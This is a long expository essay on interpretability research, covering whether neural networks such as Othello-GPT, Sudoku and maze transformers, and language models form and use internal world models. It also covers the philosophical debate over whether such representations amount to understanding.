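Outsiders can test the most capable language models only by their answers, and even a complete set of answers would not reveal how a model produces them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks small enough to test on every possible input. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that is a complete record of its behaviour. Plotting a single neuron's activation at every pixel likewise produces a picture of what that neuron computes.

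### Two networks that draw the same skull

One of the pictures, a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from a screen of 15. The site then made new pictures by randomly changing the networks that had generated those favourites, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors didn't have to aim for anything in particular. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical, and then face-like, long before any of them looked like a skull.

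Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same structure as the bred one, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to output the same colours. The two skulls look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the left and right sides don't match in any of the 12 layers before the output.

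Changing a single weight also affects the two networks differently. In the bred network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry. The trained network's features might look scrambled only because each one is spread over many neurons. To check this, the researchers changed many weights at once in random proportions. This produced meaningful variations of the bred skull, but not of the trained one.

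They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, such as drawing the two halves of the face. It is entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another.

A table of tic-tac-toe moves showed in principle that perfect outputs can come from very different designs. The skulls show the same thing in two real networks that share a structure and were tested on every input they will ever receive. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent on observed data but different under intervention. Poor outputs can also mislead. A map drawn from the Manhattan network's routes looked far more broken than the map inside the network.

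Unlike editing activations, changing a weight shows how a network would respond to being altered, for example by further training. The network trained to draw a skull may be a bad starting point for drawing other skulls, which is Kumar and colleagues' main worry, but changing its weights doesn't show what a probe could read from the unaltered network.

### From one picture to other networks

The skull network was trained on every pixel it would ever have to colour, so using symmetry had little benefit. Separate mechanisms for the two halves worked as well as one shared mechanism. A network that learns Othello from a sample of games has to handle games it has never seen, so a general rule is useful. Kumar and colleagues accept that training one network on very many skulls might lead it to represent their common symmetry, and they leave that experiment to others.

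The comparison also changes several things at once, including human choice and the gradual growth of the network. An earlier experiment that the paper cites suggests the lack of a fixed goal matters. When researchers used the same evolutionary method to reproduce specific Picbreeder pictures, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original networks.

Most of Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes from inconsistent answers. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. The researchers take such failures as hints that a model has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept.

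That is an inference from outputs to internals, and the paper's own skull examples give reason to distrust such inferences. A model with a single adding mechanism could still fail on animals if it passed the wrong numbers to that mechanism. The Othello network's local rules, which the paper also cites, are better evidence because researchers traced them through the weights.

Training may also constrain a network's internals more than the skulls suggest. Henry (2026), in *Three Ideas and a Black Box*, describes a paper by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun on JEPAs, the family of networks that includes V-JEPA 2. Balestriero and LeCun argue that separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene, such as a picture and its caption. They say next-token prediction doesn't meet this condition because it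 pairs one piece of a document with another. The result therefore doesn't cover most of the networks in this field.

### Neurons that may already be legible

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) takes a much more optimistic view of what networks look like inside. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argues that the neurons of modern networks can mostly be understood one at a time. Many researchers had given up on single neurons because some seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They usually attributed this to superposition.

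The essay's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which researchers could interpret almost none of the last layer's neurons. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, and could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that began with one function and took on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on the thresholds used.

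Other studies support parts of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders.

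Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea in another Qwen model, which uses only some groups of its neurons, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, since few random passages mention, say, Colorado. Passages that nearly fit the description would be a harder test. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

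inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their prediction error may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each of those neurons might have a clear description, and the whole computation would still be far too large for a person to follow. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two other doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

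Cammarata's claim conflicts less than it seems to with that of Kumar and colleagues, because they count different things. Cammarata counts how many jobs each neuron has, while fracture is about how many mechanisms share the same job. Othello-GPT's line-detecting neurons are clean in Cammarata's sense, yet Kumar and colleagues use the same network as an example of fracture, because it relies on many local rules instead of a general one. Counting neurons also doesn't measure overlap in the residual stream, where the Manhattan network stores thousands of intersections. If Cammarata is right, networks will be easier to inspect, but researchers will still have to find out what each one represents about the world.

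### Reading a fact that the network ignores

A network can hold a fact that its output does not depend on. Take a network that has to return whatever number x it receives. It has three units between input and output. Units 1 and 3 hold x, unit 2 always holds 0, and

output = 2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3).

A probe reads x perfectly from unit 1, although the output would be the same if unit 1 held anything else.

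Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test whether a probe has memorised its answers. High selectivity means that much of the probe's accuracy comes from something real in the network's activations, but does not show that the network uses it.

A probe's margin over its control also depends on which control the researcher chooses. For Othello, one could train a control probe on boards randomly reassigned among the games. The test games are new, so memorising doesn't help, and the probe can do little better than answer "empty" for every square, which is right about 53% of the time. Against this control, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" has a margin of about 99 − 53 = 46 points. But Garg's baseline classifier, which ignores flips, got 80% of squares right and would have a margin of 27 points. Only the remaining 19 points are evidence that the network's activations contain anything about flips.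 A control is therefore informative only if it includes every explanation the researcher wants to rule out.

The best way to test whether a network uses a fact it represents is to intervene, as most of the stronger studies did. But an intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the fact is unused. The edit may be at the wrong layer, which is one reason why last-layer chess probes are so inconclusive, or the network may keep another copy of the fact. In the example, someone who edited only unit 1 would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use x.

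### Looking for the wrong variables

A probe can also fail because the researcher trained it to predict the wrong thing, as the switch from black and white to "mine" and "yours" showed in Othello. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* gives a more thorough example using Sudoku, in which every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, with each step naming a cell and a digit. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then trained three sets of linear probes on its activations after it had read the clues but before it had filled in a cell.

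| Question for the probes | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Can this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | about 100% |
| Does this row, column or box contain this digit? | 243 | about 100% |

Someone who had tried only the first question, the natural one for a person looking at the grid, would have concluded that the network represents the board rather poorly. But the rules depend on rows, columns and boxes. For a given digit and an empty cell, let a, b and c be 1 if the cell's row, column and box already contain the digit, and 0 if they do not. The digit can go in the cell only if

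a + b + c = 0,

which a weighted sum can check. The same three numbers do not reveal what is in a cell. If the cell holds a 7, all three are 1, but they are also 1 if the cell is empty and there are other 7s in its row, column and box.

The directions of the 729 probes fit this explanation closely. Suppose the direction for "7 can go here" is the sum of three equally strong and unrelated directions, one each for the row, column and box. The directions for two cells should then have a cosine of 1/3 if the cells share one of the three, and 2/3 if they share two, as neighbours in the same row and box do. In layer 6, the averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and cells that shared nothing had a cosine near zero.

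The network also uses these directions. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the network changed its next move in about 99% of 300 cases. At the layers where the edit worked best, about three quarters of the new moves were legal on the original board. The researchers tested only one network and one kind of edit.

Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, this world model is hardly "learned", because summing nine possible entries in the input shows whether the clues put a 7 in the top row. But the input also contained the contents of each cell, each as a single token, and the activations at this position no longer reveal them reliably. The network made the constraints easy to read and the cells harder, so the study is most informative about which information a network keeps.

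A researcher whose probe fails can try other variables, and the rules of the task are a good place to look for them. The researcher can also use sparse autoencoders to find candidates without labels. But every new attempt is another chance to find something by luck. Intervening on the chosen variable, as in the Sudoku study, is a good safeguard because the intervention can still fail after a probe has succeeded.

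### Interventions that work by a side route

Interventions can produce exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), and the network with three units is enough to follow the argument. When x is 3, the units hold (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose a researcher believes that the network stores x as the sum of units 1 and 2. On ordinary runs that sum does equal x, because unit 2 is always 0. To make the network behave as if x were 5, the researcher raises the sum from 3 to 5 by adding 1 to each of the two units. The units now hold (4, 1, 3), and the output is

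2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

The prediction came true, but the belief behind it is wrong. The output does not depend on unit 1, and unit 2 never varies on ordinary runs. Unit 3, which carries x, still holds 3. The edit worked by activating a dormant part of the network.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2. One of their tasks used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They searched one part of the network for a direction that would switch the answer when they replaced the activations along it with those from another sentence. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that later computations ignore. In the small network, removing the ignored part, unit 1, would mean copying only unit 2, which is 0 in every run, so nothing would change. The ignored part is needed because it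 determines the size of the edit, even though the edit affects the output only through the dormant part.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that explanations everyone would accept as sound can also count as illusions by this standard, because a network may spread a real variable over parts that affect the output and parts that don't. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Both sides can agree that a successful edit needs further checks, such as testing the parts of a direction separately and seeing whether the edited activations resemble any that occur naturally.

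Edits based on averages are less exposed to the problem. In the small network, the average difference between runs with x = 5 and runs with x = 3 is (2, 0, 2). Adding it to (3, 0, 3) gives (5, 0, 5), exactly what the network computes when x is 5. The edit leaves the dormant unit unchanged because that unit doesn't differ between the runs. Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi using directions averaged over real visits to each intersection, so their result is fairly safe from this problem. The first Othello edits are more vulnerable, since they changed the activations in whatever way would alter the probe's reading. Simpler edits along fixed directions later worked just as well, which makes this less of a concern.

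### Interventions that work in one direction

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that adding something to a network's representation can work better than removing it. They trained transformers to solve mazes on grids of up to seven by seven cells. The input lists every pair of connected cells, separated by semicolons, followed by the start and the target, and the network has to output the path. Because the input describes the maze completely, the maze is not a latent state, and the study is about whether the network uses an internal version of it.

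The researchers examined two networks, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer collect the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at the semicolons and looked for features that indicated a particular connection. Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan used two features together, one specific to the connection and one active for all connections.

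Spies and colleagues added a connection by switching its feature on at every semicolon, then checked whether the network's path used the new opening. They removed a connection by setting its feature to zero, then checked whether the path avoided it. Adding generally worked better than removing. They suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection exists than on the absence of such signs. Alternatively, removal may be harder because setting the feature to zero leaves the names of the two cells in the input, where later layers may still use them. Later layers of the Othello network similarly restored a disc that researchers had changed.

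For Stan, every attempt to remove a connection failed, but for a different reason. The test has to start from a maze with an extra connection, which makes the input longer than any in training. Stan could not solve such mazes even without an edit, because it learns a separate vector for each input position, as the chess networks did, and had no useful vectors for the extra positions. The failure is therefore not evidence about how Stan represents connections. When the researchers added the extra connection in the activations instead of the input, Stan used it in 35% of cases, so its later layers could handle mazes with more connections than its input format allowed.

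Stan also shows how an intervention can fail on a representation that the network does use. An earlier study had used linear probes to find representations of maze connections in networks, but editing those representations did not change the networks' paths. Spies and colleagues think that an edit along a single probe direction also disturbed the feature that all connections share. The best response to a one-sided or failed intervention is to check that the network can do the task on the unedited input, then try making the same change in more than one way.

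### Maps that can match anything

When a simple probe finds nothing, researchers can try a more powerful one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences, starting from a widely used standard called *causal abstraction*. By this standard, an algorithm describes a network if some map can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back, so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. Researchers usually use only linear maps, but the standard doesn't require this.

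Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. To test a match, a researcher uses the map to translate the activations into variables, changes one variable, and translates the result back into activations. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can translate the changed variables into whatever activations make the network give the right output, so the match can come from the map rather than the network. In an experiment, they got a 100% accurate match between untrained language models and an algorithm for the task with Mary and John, even though the models could not do the task.

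This is why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require researchers to choose a class of simple maps beforehand. The failure of a linear probe does not prove that the state is missing, as the Sudoku cells and Othello colours show. But defenders of world models cannot answer every such failure by saying that the state is there in a more complicated form, because with enough complexity that is true of any network. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

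A partial solution is to apply the same kind of map to an untrained network and compare the results. The first nonlinear probes for Othello passed this check, since they recovered the board far more accurately from the trained network than from the untrained one. An unrestricted map would fail, because it would be equally accurate on both.

### Several explanations for one network

Even with restrictions, more than one explanation may fit. Imagine two switches and a lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up. One procedure checks whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and lights the lamp if only the first is true. Another checks whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right one is, and lights the lamp if either is true. The two procedures always produce the same result, but they compute different intermediate facts.

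In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation and test each one by the usual criteria. They repeatedly found several circuits (parts of the network) that could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed intervention tests, and the same algorithm could match more than one set of activations.

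A researcher who finds one good explanation therefore cannot assume that it is the only one. Most studies of larger networks look for only one explanation, so they would miss any others. The researchers themselves suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it.

Different explanations of how a network works may still agree about which latent state it represents. Researchers dispute how Othello-GPT computes who owns each disc, but the leading accounts all include a representation of ownership. The problem is more serious when the explanations differ over the state itself. For example, researchers could read both a force and an ellipse fairly well from the orbit networks, but nobody has edited either one to see whether the predicted path changes.

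### The seven cases side by side

For each of the seven cases, the table lists the most informative test on each side and the question those tests leave open. The evidence for video games and language models comes from several networks, so two tests in the same row may have been run on different networks.

| Case | Latent state | Test for | Test against | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
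| Othello | Who owns each disc | Editing a disc changes the legal moves to match, even on boards no game can reach (Li and colleagues) | Late in the game, the moves are often legal before the full board is readable (Nanda and colleagues) | Whether the many local rules amount to one general procedure, and whether they cause the illegal moves |
| Chess | The piece on each square | Deleting a piece from the represented board raises the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% (Karvonen) | All 24 models break the rules, and those trained to make the board readable still fail (Balogh and Jelasity) | Whether those 24 models use a board in earlier layers |
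| Manhattan taxi rides | The current intersection and the streets | Moving the taxi in the activations produces the right turn in 93.0% of scenes (Beckmann and colleagues) | The model treats two routes to the same place alike only half the time (Vafa and colleagues) | What causes the failures that remain when the position signal is stronger |
| Random processes | Which state the process is in | Activations distinguish beliefs that give the same odds for the next symbol (Shai and colleagues) | A transformer built by hand predicts perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs | Whether trained networks use the parts of a belief that matter only for later symbols |
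| Planetary orbits | Velocities, masses and the force | A linear probe on the frozen network predicts the force with a correlation of 0.91 (Internò and colleagues) | After training on examples of the force, the network's predictions follow no simple law (Vafa and colleagues) | Whether the network uses the force to predict positions |
| Video games | Events and objects no longer on the screen | With most of the picture hidden, one video model keeps track of an unseen ball for 1.1 seconds (Xie and Alanwar) | Models tend to resume an event where the camera left it (Lu and colleagues) | Whether a model that fails has lost the state or does not use it |
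| Language models | Where places are, and how things stand in a text | Probes locate places more accurately from a language model than from word vectors (Barenholtz) | Models fail at tasks on a grid that is readable in their activations (Lepori and colleagues) | Whether the most capable models track and use such states in ordinary text |

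## From representing a state to understanding it

Suppose further experiments showed that each network in that table represents its latent state and uses it. Many people would conclude that the networks understand something, such as Othello, Manhattan or the situations that texts describe. Philosophers dispute two steps in that inference. The first is from the claim that a network contains a readable pattern that affects its output to the claim that the pattern represents a particular thing in the world. The second is from the claim that the network represents a thing to the claim that it understands it.

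### When a match counts as a representation

On a railway map, the lines between the dots match the tracks between the stations. Philosophers call this a *structural correspondence*, meaning that the items in one structure can be paired with the items in another so that the relations among them match. Such correspondences are common, even between things that don't represent each other. For example, three stones of different weights correspond to three cities of different sizes, but the stones don't represent the cities. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argued that a correspondence helps determine what something represents only if the system uses it.

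In one of Shea's examples, a person's neurons differ slightly in colour. Somebody might find a way to pair the neurons with nearby objects so that the differences in colour match some relation among the objects. But no process in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the colours represent nothing.

Place cells in a rat's brain are a better candidate. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. Several models of route planning propose that the brain activates this network while the rat is away from those locations, to find the shortest route to a goal. If that is right, the rat's success depends on how well the connections match the layout of the locations, because strong connections between cells for distant locations would produce bad routes.

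Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applied this condition to models trained on text and divided it into two parts:

- **Causal sensitivity** means that later processing responds to the internal relation, as nothing in the brain responds to the hue of neurons.
- **Success relevance** means that the system does its task well because the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog catches no more flies because of it.

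Othello-GPT comes close to meeting both. When its internal board is edited, its moves change to match, so it succeeds only while that board matches the true position. But these edits change who owns a disc, not how the squares relate to one another. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) plotted the directions that linear probes had found for each square and saw the rows and columns of the board. They did not test whether the network uses that layout. Li and colleagues had seen a weaker, more jumbled version of the layout in probes trained on random projections of the moves, so the probing method may produce some of it.

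### Warsaw, Kraków and the task of a language model

Text adds another complication, because patterns in how people use words mirror the world. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models' activations for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" modestly match the similarities between the colours. Williams points out that the models may be relying only on how people use colour words, in which case the match with the colours is a side effect. Barenholtz's word vectors raised the same doubt about maps of the world.

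To decide between the two explanations, we need to know what counts as success for a language model. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people heard about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams proposes to identify a model's task by looking at which outcomes its training reinforced. Next-token prediction reinforces probable continuations whether or not they are true. Many chatbots are then trained on people's ratings of their answers, and raters favour some answers because they are true. Williams concludes that these models can have the task of answering correctly.

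However, ratings reinforce what raters believe, which is a better guide to the truth than word frequencies but can still be wrong. A rater who had missed the news from Poland, for example, would reward "Warsaw".

A model trained only to predict text could also rely on the real capitals. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct answer and adjust it. Williams suggests an experiment to test whether a model relies on the real capitals. Australia probably appears more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja, so the structure of word use differs from the structure of countries and their capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match one structure or the other more closely and see which change improves its performance more.

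The existing evidence falls short of this. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that adding one vector to a model's activations could turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming its country. But they did not compare this effect with that of disrupting the structure of word use. They also scored the answers against the facts, although their models had been trained only to predict text. So under Williams's condition, it is possible but unproven that models trained on text represent places themselves and not just how people talk about them.

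### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz, who also worked on the Manhattan study, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each requiring its own evidence from inside the network.

| Tier | What the network connects | Evidence required | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature that responds to the thing however it is described, responds most strongly only to that thing, and changes the output when edited | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
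| State of the world | Facts about things, including facts that change | Probes that read the state, and edits that change the output to match | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A mechanism that computes the rule, and correct answers to new cases | Addition on a circle |

The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When researchers at Anthropic held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but such a large edit reveals little about what the feature does at normal strength.

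The example for the highest tier comes from a separate 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues. They trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Training had penalised large weights, which favours a compact rule over a memorised table.

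The researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To choose an answer to a + b, it gives each candidate c a score close to

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

summed over five values of k. The correct answer gets the maximum of 1 from every term. To see why one term isn't enough, take k = 1. The wrong answer 14 then scores 0.998, almost the same as 13. With k = 40, it scores −0.61, but now the wrong answer 30 scores 0.99. That answer scores only 0.59 with k = 1, so adding the terms leaves 13 clearly ahead. By switching off either this mechanism or everything else, the researchers could follow the rule as it developed alongside the memorised answers, which the network later discarded.

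This is strong evidence that training can replace a table with a rule. It is less clear whether it shows understanding of a principle. A pocket calculator also applies a general rule, and few people would say it understands addition. Unlike the calculator, the network found its rule from examples, but the experiment does not show that it could use the rule for anything else, such as subtraction.

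Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding *crystallized*, because the rule is fixed once training ends. *Fluid* understanding would mean finding a new rule while working on a problem. They considered language models weak at this, citing the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. That assessment is out of date, because later models score much higher on these puzzles. The scores don't show what the models do internally to find the rules.

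### Several mechanisms at once

A network may have a top-tier mechanism without relying on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and vary widely in quality. Claude 3.5, for example, correctly adds 36 and 59 by combining three mechanisms. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that it ends in 95.

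Sometimes the mechanisms conflict. Researchers have found one that checks whether an argument is logically valid regardless of its content, but others respond to how plausible the statements are and outweigh it. As a result, models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about edible fruits.

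Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success gives limited grounds for trust, because it doesn't show which mechanisms produced it. People use shortcuts too, but they can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases. So there may be no single answer to whether a chess model understands the position when it tracks the board well but still makes illegal moves.

### A computer made of dominoes

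Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even perfect tracking would not amount to understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules for how those states change, which is a stricter definition than Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's. They accept that AI models may come to understand things, but deny that understanding consists of having a world model.

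Their main example is a machine that Douglas Hofstadter imagined. It is built from dominoes that spring back up shortly after falling, so a chain of them can carry one signal after another. Chains can split, join and loop, which is enough to make a computer. This one tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips over the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that check possible divisors. If any divisor is found, a signal runs down the "divisor stretch"; otherwise, a signal runs down the "prime stretch".

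Now someone points at a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. An observer who has tracked every domino can reply that its neighbour never fell, nor did the one before that, and so on back through the machine. This is accurate, but a much better answer is that 641 is prime. As an argument:

1. A world model of the machine tracks the dominoes and how they knock one another over.
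2. To understand why the domino stays up, one has to grasp that 641 is prime.
3. Tracking dominoes, however thoroughly, does not supply the idea of a prime number.
4. Therefore, one can have a complete world model of the machine without understanding it.

We can test this by comparing the observer with a mathematician who knows only what the machine is for. If the input is 642, both predict that the domino will fall, the observer by simulating the machine and the mathematician because 642 is even. If somebody rebuilds the machine with a different layout, the observer has to simulate it again but the mathematician's answer stays the same, which supports the second premise.

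But suppose somebody glues the domino down and enters 642. The observer correctly predicts that the domino will stay up, while the mathematician expects it to fall. "641 is prime" explains why the domino stays up only if the machine works as intended, and whether it does is a fact about the dominoes. Understanding the machine therefore takes knowledge of both the arithmetic and the dominoes.

The first premise is the weakest. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg let the researcher choose which abstraction of the world to look for, so "the machine has found a divisor" can count as a state just as a list of dominoes can. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply. They argue that if any abstraction can count as a state, defenders can answer every failure by adding another state, and no evidence could show the theory to be wrong.

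They are right about the general claim that all understanding consists in some world model, but a claim about one network and one state can still be wrong. Researchers could train a network to predict the dominoes, then train a probe to detect whether the input is prime and test it on new numbers. They could then edit the activations for 641 so that the probe classifies it as "not prime", and check whether the network predicts a signal in the divisor stretch. If the network merely simulates each domino, the edit should not produce that prediction.

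Two further examples are harder to answer by adding states. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about primes that are sums of two squares, such as 13 = 4 + 9, is easy to check, but many mathematicians find it hard to understand. Karl Popper made a similar point about Niels Bohr's atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Someone can picture the orbits perfectly without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. In both cases, the person doesn't know the reason for a choice, and none of the experiments on boards and maps tests for knowledge of such reasons.

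### The octopus argument, premise by premise

Bender and Koller's argument about the octopus attacks an earlier step, from text to the things that text is about:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends.
2. A model trained only on form receives the expressions but nothing outside language.
3. A learner cannot recover a relation if it is given only one side of it.
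4. Therefore, a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The networks trained on games are evidence against the third premise. Othello-GPT was trained only on moves and came to represent the state of the board. The premise is false if it means that a learner can discover nothing about the side it never sees.

A narrower version of the argument survives. If every random game in Othello-GPT's training data were rotated by a half-turn, C5 would become F4 and every other square would swap with the one opposite. The rotated games would be exactly as likely as the originals, because the starting position looks the same after a half-turn and the rules are the same in every direction. The data therefore can't show which end of a physical board C5 is on. The network can recover how the squares relate to one another, but not which physical square each token names. Researchers supply that link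 when they label their probes. The link doesn't matter for playing legal moves, but the argument about the word "coconut" concerns its link to the actual object.

The world has fewer symmetries than an Othello board, so perhaps only one way of matching words to things would fit everything people write. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that simple linear maps can align the activations of models trained on text with those of models trained on images. It takes this as a sign that text implicitly contains information about what words refer to. But someone normally has to specify which words go with which pictures to fit such a map. The result is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of models have similarly structured activations than that a model trained on text could match words to things on its own.

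Games are also an unusually favourable case, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas texts leave things out. Results about boards also can't refute the first premise, because it is a definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that if understanding means linking words to speakers' intentions, a system that deals only with words fails by definition, whatever it can do. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) recommends separating the things that people call understanding. Text is enough if the word means knowledge of structure, but if it means being able to act in the world, a learner also needs motor skills connected to words.

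### Why build a model at all?

Some researchers still deny that language models contain any model of the world. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Perc, 2025) describes language models as walks through a vast graph of linguistic transitions, not as systems that form beliefs. But almost any mechanism could produce such walks. Othello-GPT's games, for example, are walks through a graph of possible moves, and the network chooses each move using an internal representation of the board.

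Barenholtz, who knows about the probes that found Othello boards and the coordinates of cities, makes a more interesting case in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*. He denies that people have an inner model of the world either. He argues that the brain exists to produce useful behaviour, so if the senses supply enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information to guide behaviour directly, without first building a model of the world.

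For a network, the extra step can save work. By representing the board, Othello-GPT can compute the effect of past moves once and use the result for every square, rather than going back to the whole list of moves to judge each possible next move. The edits to Othello boards and taxi positions show that some networks take this step. Where a direct route takes little computation, as it does late in an Othello game, they partly bypass the step, as Barenholtz would expect.

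The networks' representations also fit part of his view. Othello-GPT codes discs as "mine" and "yours", the Sudoku network tracks which digits can still go where, and the Manhattan network groups intersections by their exits. All three representations are organised around what can happen next. But by Williams's condition, a pattern that guides action also represents the world if it guides action well because it matches the world.

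### Whether to drop the word

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that asking whether a network "understands" its input is likely to cause misunderstandings. They propose asking instead whether it builds a world model in their sense, because experiments can answer that. Their advice would have spared the field some confusion, because Bender and Koller can deny that a network understands and Beckmann and Queloz can affirm it even if they all agree about its activations.

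However, a definition of a world model that covers only the current state leaves out part of what we mean by understanding. When we say that a person understands chess, we expect them to make legal moves in strange positions as well as familiar ones, and to have some ability to say why a move is good. The definition requires neither, so a chess network can come close to meeting it and still make illegal moves after a random opening. If researchers had asked only whether the network represented the board, they could have stopped once Karvonen's probes had found the board and his edits had worked. Balogh and Jelasity went further because they wanted to know whether the model could be relied on to follow the rules.

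The word "understanding" also draws attention to abilities that nobody can yet test well, such as seeing the point of a proof. Even if papers stopped using the word, people would still decide how far to trust a system by whether it seems to understand.

It may be more useful to keep the word "understand" and require anyone who uses it to say what they expect the network to do. For example, someone who says the taxi network understands Manhattan could mean that it would plan a route around a missing street if researchers removed that street from its internal map.
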